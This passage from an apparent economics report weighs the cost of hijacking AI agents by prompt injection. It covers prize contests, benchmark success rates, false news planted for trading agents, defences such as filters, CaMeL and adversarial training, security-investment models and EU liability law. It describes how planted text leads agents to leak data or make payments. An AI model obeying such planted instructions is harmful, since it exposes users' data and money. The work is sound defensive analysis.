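The largest collections of attempts come from competitions in which people try to hijack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked 22 AI models in 44 realistic scenarios, either by writing to the agent as a user or by planting text for it to read. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 succeeded, for example by getting an agent to reveal private data or make an illicit payment. Not all of these successes would be useful to a thief, because the contest also covered misinformation and other prohibited content.

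Gray Swan's next series of contests dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They had to get an agent to do something harmful without its user noticing, which is closer to what a real thief would want.

| Contest | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Prize pool | Prize money per success |
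|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect attacks, spring 2025 | 1.8 million | Over 60,000 | About 3.3% | $171,800 | About $2.90 |
| Indirect attacks, results published March 2026 | Over 240,000 | Over 8,000 | About 3.3% | $40,000 | About $5 |

In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) gave a higher total for the second contest, 272,000 attacks, probably because that figure included a preliminary round that the paper left out. Every model failed at least some of the time. The two contests used different models and tasks, so the matching success rates don't mean that agents had stopped improving.

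The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped publish the second set of results with the UK institute, Gray Swan and several AI developers, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. This makes the results more independent than a developer's own tests, although developers also helped pay for the contest. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that participants would not concentrate on a famous one. They switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, so a company that leaves it on may see a different hijacking rate.

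Gray Swan held further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In November the report described a three-week contest, with larger prizes, to attack agents in the form that customers use. Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors, called it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

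### Why prize money is not a price

The prize money per successful attack, in the last column of the table, depends on a prize pool that the organisers fix in advance. If participants had found twice as many successful attacks, the figure would have halved without any attack becoming easier to find, so it is not a market price for hijacking an agent.

Most participants also earn nothing. In 2025 Gray Swan paid 161 people out of thousands, an average of $1,067 each, and offered the top ten fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the UK institute. Some of the others presumably took part for practice, reputation or fun. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest to hijack a defended email assistant, with $10,000 in prize money. It attracted 621 registrations, so the prizes averaged about $16 per registration, far too low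 to be a realistic wage for security research.

The time people spent is a better measure of the attacks' cost. If each of the 464 participants in the later contest worked ten hours, and their time was worth the $20 an hour assumed earlier for an Instagram thief, their labour was worth $92,800 in total, or at most $11.60 per success. The ten hours is an invented figure, and skilled participants could earn more than $20 an hour elsewhere.

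The market price of an attack would also depend on what a buyer could steal with it. A successful contest attack only opens a fictional mailbox, which contains nothing worth stealing. Contestants don't risk arrest, and they can see how the agent responds and revise their attack before submitting it for judging. Someone who emails a real company's agent may never learn why the attack failed. But a real attacker can reuse an attack that works, so competitions are better evidence of the cost of finding an attack than of the cost of repeating it.

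### What developers report about their newest models

Gray Swan has turned successful attacks from its contests into a benchmark that AI developers can run against new models. Because the attacks already exist, this comes closer to measuring what it costs to repeat an attack. Developers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports they release with their models.

Anthropic reported that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external benchmark, which suggests a rate below 2.0% if the test was the same.

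OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same month, used 1,810 attacks from the contests of early 2026. The success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At one cent an attempt, 15 attempts cost 15 cents, so each success would cost at most 56 cents against Sol, $1.76 against Astra and $7.50 against Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI may have used different selections of attacks, so these figures don't reliably rank the two companies. VentureBeat reported that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 gave no figure to support the company's claim of better resistance to prompt injection.

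OpenAI's internal test shows a larger improvement than Gray Swan's. The average success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra, a factor of 18, compared with a factor of about three in the external test. The two measures differ, and OpenAI had also trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker it uses in the internal test. A model may become much better at resisting the attacker it trained against without improving as much against others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warned that such percentages are not the probability of a real break-in.

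The same model can be cheap to hijack in one job and very expensive in another. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, attackers failed in all 200 attempts when the model worked in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Over 200 attempts, which would cost $2 at one cent each, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

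In Anthropic's tests, resistance to hijacking has improved most for browsing. Without safeguards, one of the company's earlier browser agents was hijacked in 31.5% of attempts across 129 test environments. With Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. If the Opus 5 result included safeguards, the comparison may overstate the newer model's improvement. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of what agents encounter online, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

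### Persistence brings diminishing returns

Repeated attacks on the same target succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent, as the simple calculation assumes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attacks in 33.6%, and 100 attacks in 63%. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. Attacks evidently worked easily in some scenarios and almost never in others.

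An attacker who tried each of 1,000 such targets once, at one cent a try, would spend $10 and hijack 47 of them, at about 21 cents each. After ten tries on each, 664 targets would remain. Another 90 tries on each of those would hijack 294 more, but at about $1.10 to $2 each. The attacker would do better to look for new targets than to persist with the difficult ones, much like Herley's mass attackers. Someone who wants a particular company's data can't switch targets, so a robust agent raises their costs far more than an average success rate suggests.

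### A test by a company that sells defences

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models from many developers, including some that publish few figures themselves. The company took realistic office tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits if customers think agents are easy to hijack, and it promotes the benchmark partly by citing how often the attacks succeed.

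Even so, the best models resisted most attacks. With five attempts per test, attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest widely available model. The average for the first 21 models tested was 34.9%, and the worst result was 91.4%, for xAI's Grok 4.5. The margins of error are large enough that the order of the leading models is uncertain.

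Three of the models also have results on the Gray Swan benchmark.

| Model | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach, five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |

Opus 5 was five times as easy to hijack in PromptArmor's test as in the other test, despite fewer attempts, while Astra did about equally well in both. PromptArmor may have found methods that Anthropic had not prepared for, or its office tasks may give an attacker better openings. A company that relied on one benchmark when buying an agent could badly misjudge what it would cost to hijack it.

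### How far the cost has risen since 2025

In late 2025, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than its main rivals, and attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had success rates as high as 92%. At one cent per attempt, sets of ten attempts on Opus 4.5 would have cost at most 30 cents per success. The equivalent cost for Opus 5 is $7.50, or 25 times as much. The attacks in the two tests may have differed in strength, so the true increase could be smaller or larger, but OpenAI's results also suggest that the cost has risen.

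An increase that large ends attacks that earn only a few dollars. It barely affects attackers who can steal a $5,000 payment or find a company with a weaker model. In PromptArmor's test, newer models were not always safer. Grok's rate improved from 91.4% with version 4.5 to 33.3% with version 4.7, but the rate for Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, worsened from 31.4% with K3 to 50.0% with K3.1 Pro. Reflection, the co-sponsor of Gray Swan's contest, had a rate of 72.9% with Beam 1.0.

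Most of the attacks behind these figures came from experts, keen amateurs or machines. Gray Swan designed its 2025 contest for security researchers, and OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find attacks by itself. Some newcomers probably succeeded, because Gray Swan offered prizes for first-time participants who broke a model. But a newcomer to the contest may be an experienced hacker, and volunteers are likely to be unusually interested and persistent. Unlike RAND's trial of AI-assisted hacking, none of these tests recruited ordinary beginners.

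The rates therefore probably overstate what low-skill attackers could achieve with their own ideas. They are a better guide to what such attackers could do with other people's attacks, if those became public before developers trained their models to resist them.

### False news for trading agents

All these tests measure whether an agent follows a stranger's instructions, but an agent can also do harm by believing false information. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a simple AI agent that reads market data and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. They showed it false news about 15 American companies and recorded roughly 10,000 decisions. False news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for conventional prompt injection.

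More capable models offered limited protection. When Wang and Saxena tried five of their strongest attacks on GPT-5, it changed its decision 45% of the time, about as often as the older GPT-4o. A model that resists almost all planted instructions can still act on planted facts, because a trading agent is supposed to act on the news.

Wang and Saxena also estimated the costs and gains. Their agent had $10,000 and could borrow the same amount again.

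| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Writing a false item with AI | Less than $0.01 |
| Posting it where agents will read it | Almost nothing |
| Size of the trade it causes, per agent | About $16,000 |
| What someone trading ahead of the agents might gain, per agent | About $10 |
| What an attacker who cannot trade gains | Nothing |

At one cent per item and a 62% success rate, changing a decision costs less than two cents on average. This is far cheaper than hijacking any of the leading models in the other tests, and one post can reach every agent that follows the same source. But the $16,000 buys shares that the victim owns, so the attacker gets none of it.

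The victim may not lose money. One false news item changed the value of the agent's account by an average of $30 to $125, depending on the type, and ordinary market movements were large enough to hide the effect. When Wang and Saxena simulated false good news over two months of real prices for six stocks, the victim ended up an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, mostly because one stock rose sharply. False bad news cost the victim an average of $309.

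To profit from the price change the agents caused, the attacker would have to trade before they did. Wang and Saxena estimated this change at $5 to $20 per $16,000 order in a thinly traded stock, or at most about 0.13%. Someone with $1,000 in the stock would gain at most about $1.25, before trading costs. By the same estimate, if 1,000 agents reacted to the same post, the possible gain would be around $10,000, or $10 per agent, but only for someone with a brokerage account, enough capital to capture it and the ability to trade quickly. Wang and Saxena measured the size of the trades in their simulation, but the $10 per agent is a rough calculation.

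Using the brokerage account would raise the attacker's expected penalty (R) as well as his costs. Brokers usually know who their customers are, and regulators already treat spreading false news to move share prices as market manipulation.

For a low-skill attacker without money to invest, the cash-out share (m) is zero, so making the agent harder to fool would not change what he earns. The Instagram thieves also used a cheap method, but they needed no capital because Meta's assistant gave them something they could sell. A trader with capital and an account is much better placed to profit from false news, even if he pays an amateur a few dollars to write and post it.

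## Which defences return the most for their cost

A company that deploys an AI agent usually can't retrain the model to make the agent harder to hijack, but it can buy a filter, redesign the agent or remove some of its permissions. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts 41 papers on defences. To choose among defences, a company needs to know how much loss each prevents per dollar. *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O’Brien and Hastings, 2025) estimates this for three controls.

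### Three controls at $30,000 each

Moulton and colleagues built a small system that answers questions by looking up documents and passing them to a language model. The documents contained 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, and the model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. An automated tool then made 915 attacks of five kinds: requests for personal data, direct instructions to the model, instructions hidden in retrieved text, attempts to make the model repeat an attacker's words, and hostile prompts written by a second model.

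The researchers estimated each attack's chance of success using Laplace's rule of succession, (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n attempts. Fifty successes in 50 attempts give 98%, and none in 50 gives 2%, so even an attack that fails every time in a short test has an estimated chance above zero. They gave each kind of attack a lowest, most likely and highest loss, citing IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. For leaked personal data, these were $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000. They then simulated each attack 10,000 times and averaged the losses.

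The return on a control is the reduction in expected loss divided by the control's cost. The researchers assumed that every control cost $30,000 a year. The first, access control, checks whether the person asking may see a document before the system retrieves it. The second, redaction, uses Microsoft's Presidio software to replace names and numbers before the model reads them. The third, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks the finished answer against a list of rules.

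| | No control | Access control | Redaction | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data leaks (50 attempts) | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Hidden orders obeyed (160 attempts) | 160 | 18 | 160 | 160 |
| Direct orders obeyed (500 attempts) | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Expected loss, all five kinds | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |
| Loss avoided per dollar spent | | $9.83 | $5.97 | $0.05 |

Access control performed best largely because the researchers simulated it by making the personal data unavailable. The system had no other documents, so it could no longer look anything up. A company could get the same result by never connecting the assistant to its files. A real policy would give authorised staff access, and the assistant could then read files on their behalf, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak case. The experiment therefore shows how well access control works against a stranger who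 questions the assistant, but not against hidden text that reaches an authorised employee's assistant.

Redaction left document retrieval working. Against leaks of personal data alone, the two controls did about equally well, avoiding $5.94 and $5.89 of loss per dollar spent. Access control did better overall because it also stopped injections. It is unclear why hiding a list of names would make a model refuse 500 direct instructions, but Moulton and colleagues describe the control in one place as hiding documents and in another as also refusing or rewriting requests, which might explain it.

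The guardrail let through as many attacks as the undefended system in four categories and slightly more in the fifth, so the $1,456 fall in expected loss can only be random variation in the simulation. The researchers tested only one configuration and thought that tuning or broader rules might improve the guardrail.

### How well the figures hold up

The researchers assumed equal prices to compare effects alone, but real prices differ. If access control cost more than 1.64 times as much as redaction, redaction would give the better return per dollar. The calculation also leaves out the value of the answers the assistant can no longer give. At equal prices, access control saves $115,459 more than redaction, so a company whose staff gain more than that each year from looking up documents would do better with redaction.

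The $30,000 is an annual cost, but the losses are for one attack of each kind, so the returns assume that all five attacks happen every year. If they happened once a decade, access control would return 98 cents per dollar. Adding the five losses may also count the same harm more than once, because an attacker can use an injection to steal personal data.

The choice of model matters even more. This model obeyed every direct order, while attackers in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in only 2% of cases within 15 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the three largest losses would total about $6,200 per set of attacks instead of $308,000. Even a perfect control would then have to stop about five sets a year to recover its $30,000 cost. A company that has paid for either a better model or an added control therefore gains less from the other.

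### How much to spend in total

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out a model of when a company should stop spending. The expected net benefit of spending z dollars on security is:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and S(z, v) is the chance that it succeeds after the company spends an extra z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks, so the expected loss before the extra spending is vL. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

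Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that enough spending brings the chance close to zero. They study two families of functions for S, the chance of a breach after spending z: S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1). Here v is the chance of a breach without that spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss vL, where L is the loss from a breach.

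If the expected loss is $100,000 and spending z dollars on security reduces it to $100,000/(1 + z/10,000), the first $10,000 halves the loss. The company should spend about $21,600 and accept the remaining $31,600 of expected loss, because beyond that point another dollar of security would save less than a dollar. For Moulton's undefended system, with one set of attacks a year, the 37% limit is about $115,400. A company could buy all three controls without exceeding that limit, but the guardrail would still be a waste of money.

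The limit can fail when spending does not have gradually diminishing returns. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, reports that mathematicians extended the result to many other functions, but that Willemson and Hausken found exceptions. For example, if an $80,000 redesign removes the whole $100,000 expected loss and anything cheaper does nothing, the company should spend 80% of the expected loss. Separating untrusted text from an agent's tools can be all-or-nothing too, since a partial separation may still let an attacker's text reach the tools.

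The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The earlier profit formula suggests that this is partly because attackers who want money leave once defence spending pushes their gain per try below zero, so the last few dollars can be the most valuable. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) calls the original model static, which matters here because attacks on agents may come in bursts after someone publishes a method.

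The spending limit is higher when losses to outsiders are counted. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), Gordon and colleagues later showed that including these losses raises optimal spending by at most 37% of their expected value. If a company expects to lose $50,000 itself and to cost its customers another $450,000, the limit is about $18,400 when only its own losses count and about $184,000 when its customers' losses are included.

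### Training, filters and limits

Training a model to ignore planted instructions lowers p, the attacker's chance of success. A filter that detects some of these instructions before the model acts on them also lowers p. Limiting what the agent may do mainly lowers V, the value of a success, or m, the share of successes the attacker can turn into money.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using five sets of ready-made attacks on office tasks. The researchers developed the PIPETTE training method themselves, so they had an interest in it doing well. CaMeL is a design that separates planning from untrusted text.

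| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks finished despite an attack | Tasks finished without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Filter: PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Filter: PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Separation: CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| Training: PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

A company can add a filter without changing the model or the agent's tools. But these filters discard the whole email or document when they suspect an injection, so the agent loses information it needs. Someone who only wants to disrupt a company's work could exploit this by planting text that sets off the filter. Filters can also block harmless material. In tests of two small models on clean tasks, PromptGuard did not lower Qwen3-4B's completion rate, but it lowered Llama-8B's from 40.2% to 32.0%. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a detector's measured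 usefulness depends on the cost of blocking harmless tasks.

CaMeL uses one model to write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so nothing in that text can add a step to the plan. In the wholesaler example, the plan might be to read the email, look up the delivery date and reply. A request for the customer list hidden in the email would arrive too late to change the plan. But the agent can't easily adapt when a legitimate email calls for something unexpected. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds that isolation makes it harder to combine information from several sources.

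On Qwen3-4B, CaMeL lost only 4 of the 97 clean tasks, and on Llama-8B it finished one more than the undefended agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest and predicts it will shrink as models get better at planning. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a year, each worth $1 to its owner, losing 4 in 97 would cost about $4,100 a year. If a hijacking costs the owner $5,000, CaMeL would save about $1,580 per attempted attack at the success rates in the table, so it would pay for the lost work if one task in 38,000 contained an attack.

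If a hijacking cost only $50, one task in 380 would have to contain an attack for this protection to pay for itself. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one web page in 124,000, and most were harmless. An agent that only summarises web pages would therefore hardly need the protection, while one that pays invoices probably would. The task values and losses are invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of building the system.

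Narrow permissions can be cheaper still, because removing access that an agent never uses doesn't make it less useful. Human approval costs more because someone has to read each request. At $20 an hour and 30 seconds per decision, approving 100,000 actions would cost about $16,700, but approving only the riskiest 1% would cost $167. Vendors are moving away from asking about every action. Willison (2026) reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for several kinds of customer. Fewer requests save time, and people may read each one more carefully, but the remaining protection depends on which actions still need approval.

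The next table shows how these defences affect an attacker who pays one cent a try, succeeds 1% of the time against an undefended agent, and keeps one in every twenty $5,000 payments. The reductions for the filter and the training come from He and colleagues' results for PromptGuard and PIPETTE. The other figures are invented.

| Defence | Term it changes | Attacker's gain per try |
|---|---|---|
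| None | | $2.49 |
| Filter that stops 69% of successes | p | $0.76 |
| Training that stops 98.6% of successes | p | $0.026 |
| $50 cap on each payment | V | $0.015 |
| The same training and cap together | p and V | −$0.010 |

The training and the cap together make this attack unprofitable, though neither does alone, because the attacker's income depends on p multiplied by V. An attacker who rewords the attack may undo part of the training but can't raise the cap, as long as ordinary code enforces it and also limits the number of payments. Human approval affects m, because a hijacked agent could prepare a transfer but not send it.

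A test that counts only hijackings may underestimate the value of limits on what the agent can do, or overestimate the model's resistance to attack. An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the agent had no tool that could carry it out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites a replication study cautioning that evaluations should report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and which actions were available.

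### What governments advise

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want a person to approve high-impact actions, and designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They say input controls, including filters for prompt injection, can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

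The guidance gives separate advice to developers, vendors and operators, and suggests that an organisation consider simplifying or dropping a low-value process before automating it. But it lists dozens of practices without prices or an order of priority, so a small company could spend its whole budget before reaching the most useful one. The advice to stick to low-risk tasks would also have ruled out Meta's use of an agent to recover accounts, and the agencies do not estimate the value of the uses that organisations would give up by following it.

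Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had explained in December 2025 why it put limits ahead of filters. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can stop the older attack by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command. Language models have no such separation, so he thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed.

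David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends using conventional code to restrict what it can do. He warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Monitoring for failed attempts can still help. He suggests that if a company can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

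He repeats a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. While reading a stranger's email, the wholesaler's assistant could then look up only what that stranger may know. Copilot would have lost access to internal files while it processed Aim's email. The drawback is that an assistant could no longer draft a reply to a customer from confidential notes in one step.

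Willison (2025) argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough. He points out that the fix for SQL injection works every time when programmers apply it correctly, and that a 99% version would have left nobody's database safe. He is right about agents that can give away something valuable, because attackers can try thousands of times for a few dollars. For an agent that can reveal only delivery dates, 99% may be more than enough.

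### Where the next dollar should go

Model makers can spread the cost of training a model to resist injection over all their customers. If, hypothetically, a maker spent $10 million on this and 10,000 companies used the model, each company's share would be $1,000, a thirtieth of the price Moulton and colleagues put on one control. Many vendors have far more than 10,000 customers. The protection also reaches companies that never read security warnings, and the vendor can improve it centrally.

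Good training also raises costs for persistent attackers. He and colleagues let automated attackers rewrite their text up to about 250 times per task. Against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, the stronger of two attackers succeeded in 70% of tasks before PIPETTE training and 5% after. At one cent a try, the cost per success would rise from at most about $3.50 to at most about $50.

However, training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. He and colleagues used two existing tools to find attacks on Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. They then trained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack on the PISmith-trained copy hijacked it in 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the most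 successful attack on the RL-Hammer-trained copy.

Training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of four such comparisons, across two models and two training methods. But Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the gap of 20 percentage points is the difference between 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. In the other three comparisons, the gap was only one or two tasks. Both trained agents were probably still safer than the untrained model, because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against that model.

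This is probably because the tools kept rewording a few tricks. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick but remains vulnerable to others. PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding new methods, and it collected even more attacks, 8,299. Training on those attacks in the same way brought the worst rate down to 20%. Developers should therefore pay for a variety of attack methods, and customers should ask how many different methods a vendor tested, not how many attacks. Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that extra spending always improves security, which is evidently not true of spending on reworded attacks.

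Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-8B finished 40.2% of clean tasks before one method trained it on RL-Hammer's collection, and only 15.5% afterward. PIPETTE avoided this loss on both small models, so the trade-off seems to depend on the quality of the training. If a model maker trains carelessly, all its customers get a less useful agent.

Companies that deploy agents can set tighter limits than model makers can, because they know what each agent needs for its job. Anthropic or OpenAI can't tell that a particular wholesaler's assistant never needs the customer list. Limits also work where better training would do little or nothing. Restricting a token to one project reduces what a thief can reach with it, even if the thief bypasses the model. A cap on trade size limits the damage when an agent acts on false news.

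A typical company should probably spend first on narrower permissions, spending caps and approval for the few actions that could do serious harm. The next step is to choose a model that resists injection well, which may cost little extra if the company already planned to buy a leading model. Fully separating planning from untrusted text is harder for a small firm to justify, unless its agent must both read strangers' messages and move money. Filters come last, as a cheap way to stop copied attacks, provided the company tests how much ordinary mail they block.

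## Who pays for the loss under law, contract and insurance

A company sees little financial reason to narrow its agent's permissions if someone else pays for the losses when the agent is hijacked. Who pays depends on liability law, the company's contract with the software vendor, and insurance. In 2026, lawmakers and insurers were both rewriting their rules for AI.

### Five parties with five different safeguards

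The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the least-cost avoider in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He thought the law should minimise the cost of accidents plus the cost of preventing them, which usually means charging the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. In a later article with Jon Hirschoff, he made the test easier to apply by letting courts ask which party was best placed to compare those costs and act on the answer, instead of working out the cheapest precaution themselves.

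With AI agents, several parties may fit that description.

| Party | Safeguards it controls |
|---|---|
| Model maker | How well the model resists planted instructions |
| Maker of the agent product | Default permissions, and the ordinary code that checks the agent's actions |
| Connector supplier | How it stores access tokens, and how fast it can cancel them |
| Deploying company | What this particular agent may reach, and which actions need approval |
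| User | A second login factor, and installing updates |

Meta is easy to identify as the least-cost avoider in its case because it built the assistant, ran it and wrote the faulty check. The wholesaler's case is harder. If its assistant emails the customer list to a stranger, the model followed instructions from the wrong person, the product allowed attachments by default, and the wholesaler never turned them off. Turning them off would have been the cheapest precaution, but the wholesaler may not have known the setting existed. The product maker did know, and could have turned attachments off by default for every customer.

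Businesses that deal with each other can agree by contract who bears some of these losses. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs little, the parties will pass a risk to whoever can reduce it most cheaply, regardless of who is legally liable. The wholesaler can at least try to bargain with its vendor. The people on its customer list have no contract with the vendor and have probably never heard of it, so they depend on the law.

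### How liability rules change spending

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product or activity causes even if it was careful, whereas under negligence it pays only if it was careless. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand defined carelessness as omitting a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A safe harbour protects a company from some claims if it has followed a defined set of precautions.

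Suppose, using invented figures, that hijackings of one vendor's agent cause an average of $1,000 of harm a year per deploying company, all of it to outsiders. For $100 per company, the vendor can train the model better and prevent 60% of the harm. For another $100, the deploying company can narrow the agent's permissions and prevent 70%. If both act, $120 of harm remains. Buyers cannot tell how well a vendor has trained its model, so they won't pay extra for better training.

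| Rule | Who takes precautions | Precautions plus remaining harm, per company |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays the victims | Neither | $1,000 |
| The vendor pays for everything | Vendor | $500 |
| The deploying company pays for everything | Deploying company | $400 |
| Each pays half | Deploying company | $400 |
| Each pays only if it was careless | Both | $320 |
| The vendor pays, unless the deploying company was careless and must pay instead | Both | $320 |

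In this example, splitting the loss equally between the vendor and the deploying company does no better than charging the deploying company alone. Once permissions are narrow, better training prevents only another $180 of harm. The training would cost the vendor $100 but save it only $90, its half of that harm, so the vendor doesn't invest in it.

A negligence rule gets both parties to act if courts can recognise good care, which is hard while researchers still disagree about which defences work. The rule also leaves the remaining $120 of harm with the victims. A company that gains only $50 a year from its agent would keep running it, because the victims bear that harm. Under the last rule in the table, the vendor would pay the $120 and add it to the price, so the company would give up the agent.

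Since 2018, Ohio's safe harbour law has given companies that follow a recognised security framework a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches. Companies like the certainty, but they will buy whatever the framework requires and may do nothing more. If a framework for AI agents had required the untuned guardrail that Moulton and colleagues tested, companies would have paid for a control that stopped almost nothing.

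### The European Union's new rules for defective software

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software makers will be strictly liable for some kinds of harm caused by products that first go on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. The directive replaces a 1985 law. Its original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026.

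Agents already on sale therefore start out under the old law. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extend this to software updates and AI systems that keep learning. A big enough upgrade could bring an existing agent under the new rules.

The recitals also settle a long argument by confirming that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers, and a company that develops a product for its own use can too. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that a tax adviser who merely drafts letters with ChatGPT doesn't become a manufacturer. That seems right, but the answer is less clear for a wholesaler that builds its own assistant on a rented model. The law exempts free, open-source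 software only if nobody supplies it in the course of business. Cline's assistant is free, but a business supplies it, so the law would probably cover a new product of that kind.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, and this includes cybersecurity. Several of the European Union's detailed provisions would help the victim of a hijacked agent:

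- A manufacturer pays in full even if a criminal exploited the defect. A court can reduce the payment if the victim was also at fault, for example by neglecting to install an update.
- A manufacturer that can still update its software cannot escape by showing that the defect appeared after the sale, or that it consisted of a missing security update.
- The maker of a finished product answers for defective components that it built in, which would include somebody else's language model. The victim can claim the whole sum from either company.
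- No contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the victim.

According to the recitals, a manufacturer also cannot make a defective product safe by attaching a warning. Anthropic's warning that its code reviewer is vulnerable to prompt injection might therefore not protect the company from a claim, though a court would consider how Anthropic had presented the product and whom it was for.

Victims usually have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Someone harmed through a flaw like EchoLeak would struggle to do this, because the vendor holds the records. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the vendor refuses. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

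A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Vendors have known about prompt injection for years, so they could hardly use this defence for prompt injection in general. They might try it for an unusual combination of flaws like the one in Copilot, but the fact that Aim's researchers found that combination suggests it was discoverable.

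### Why most of the losses fall outside

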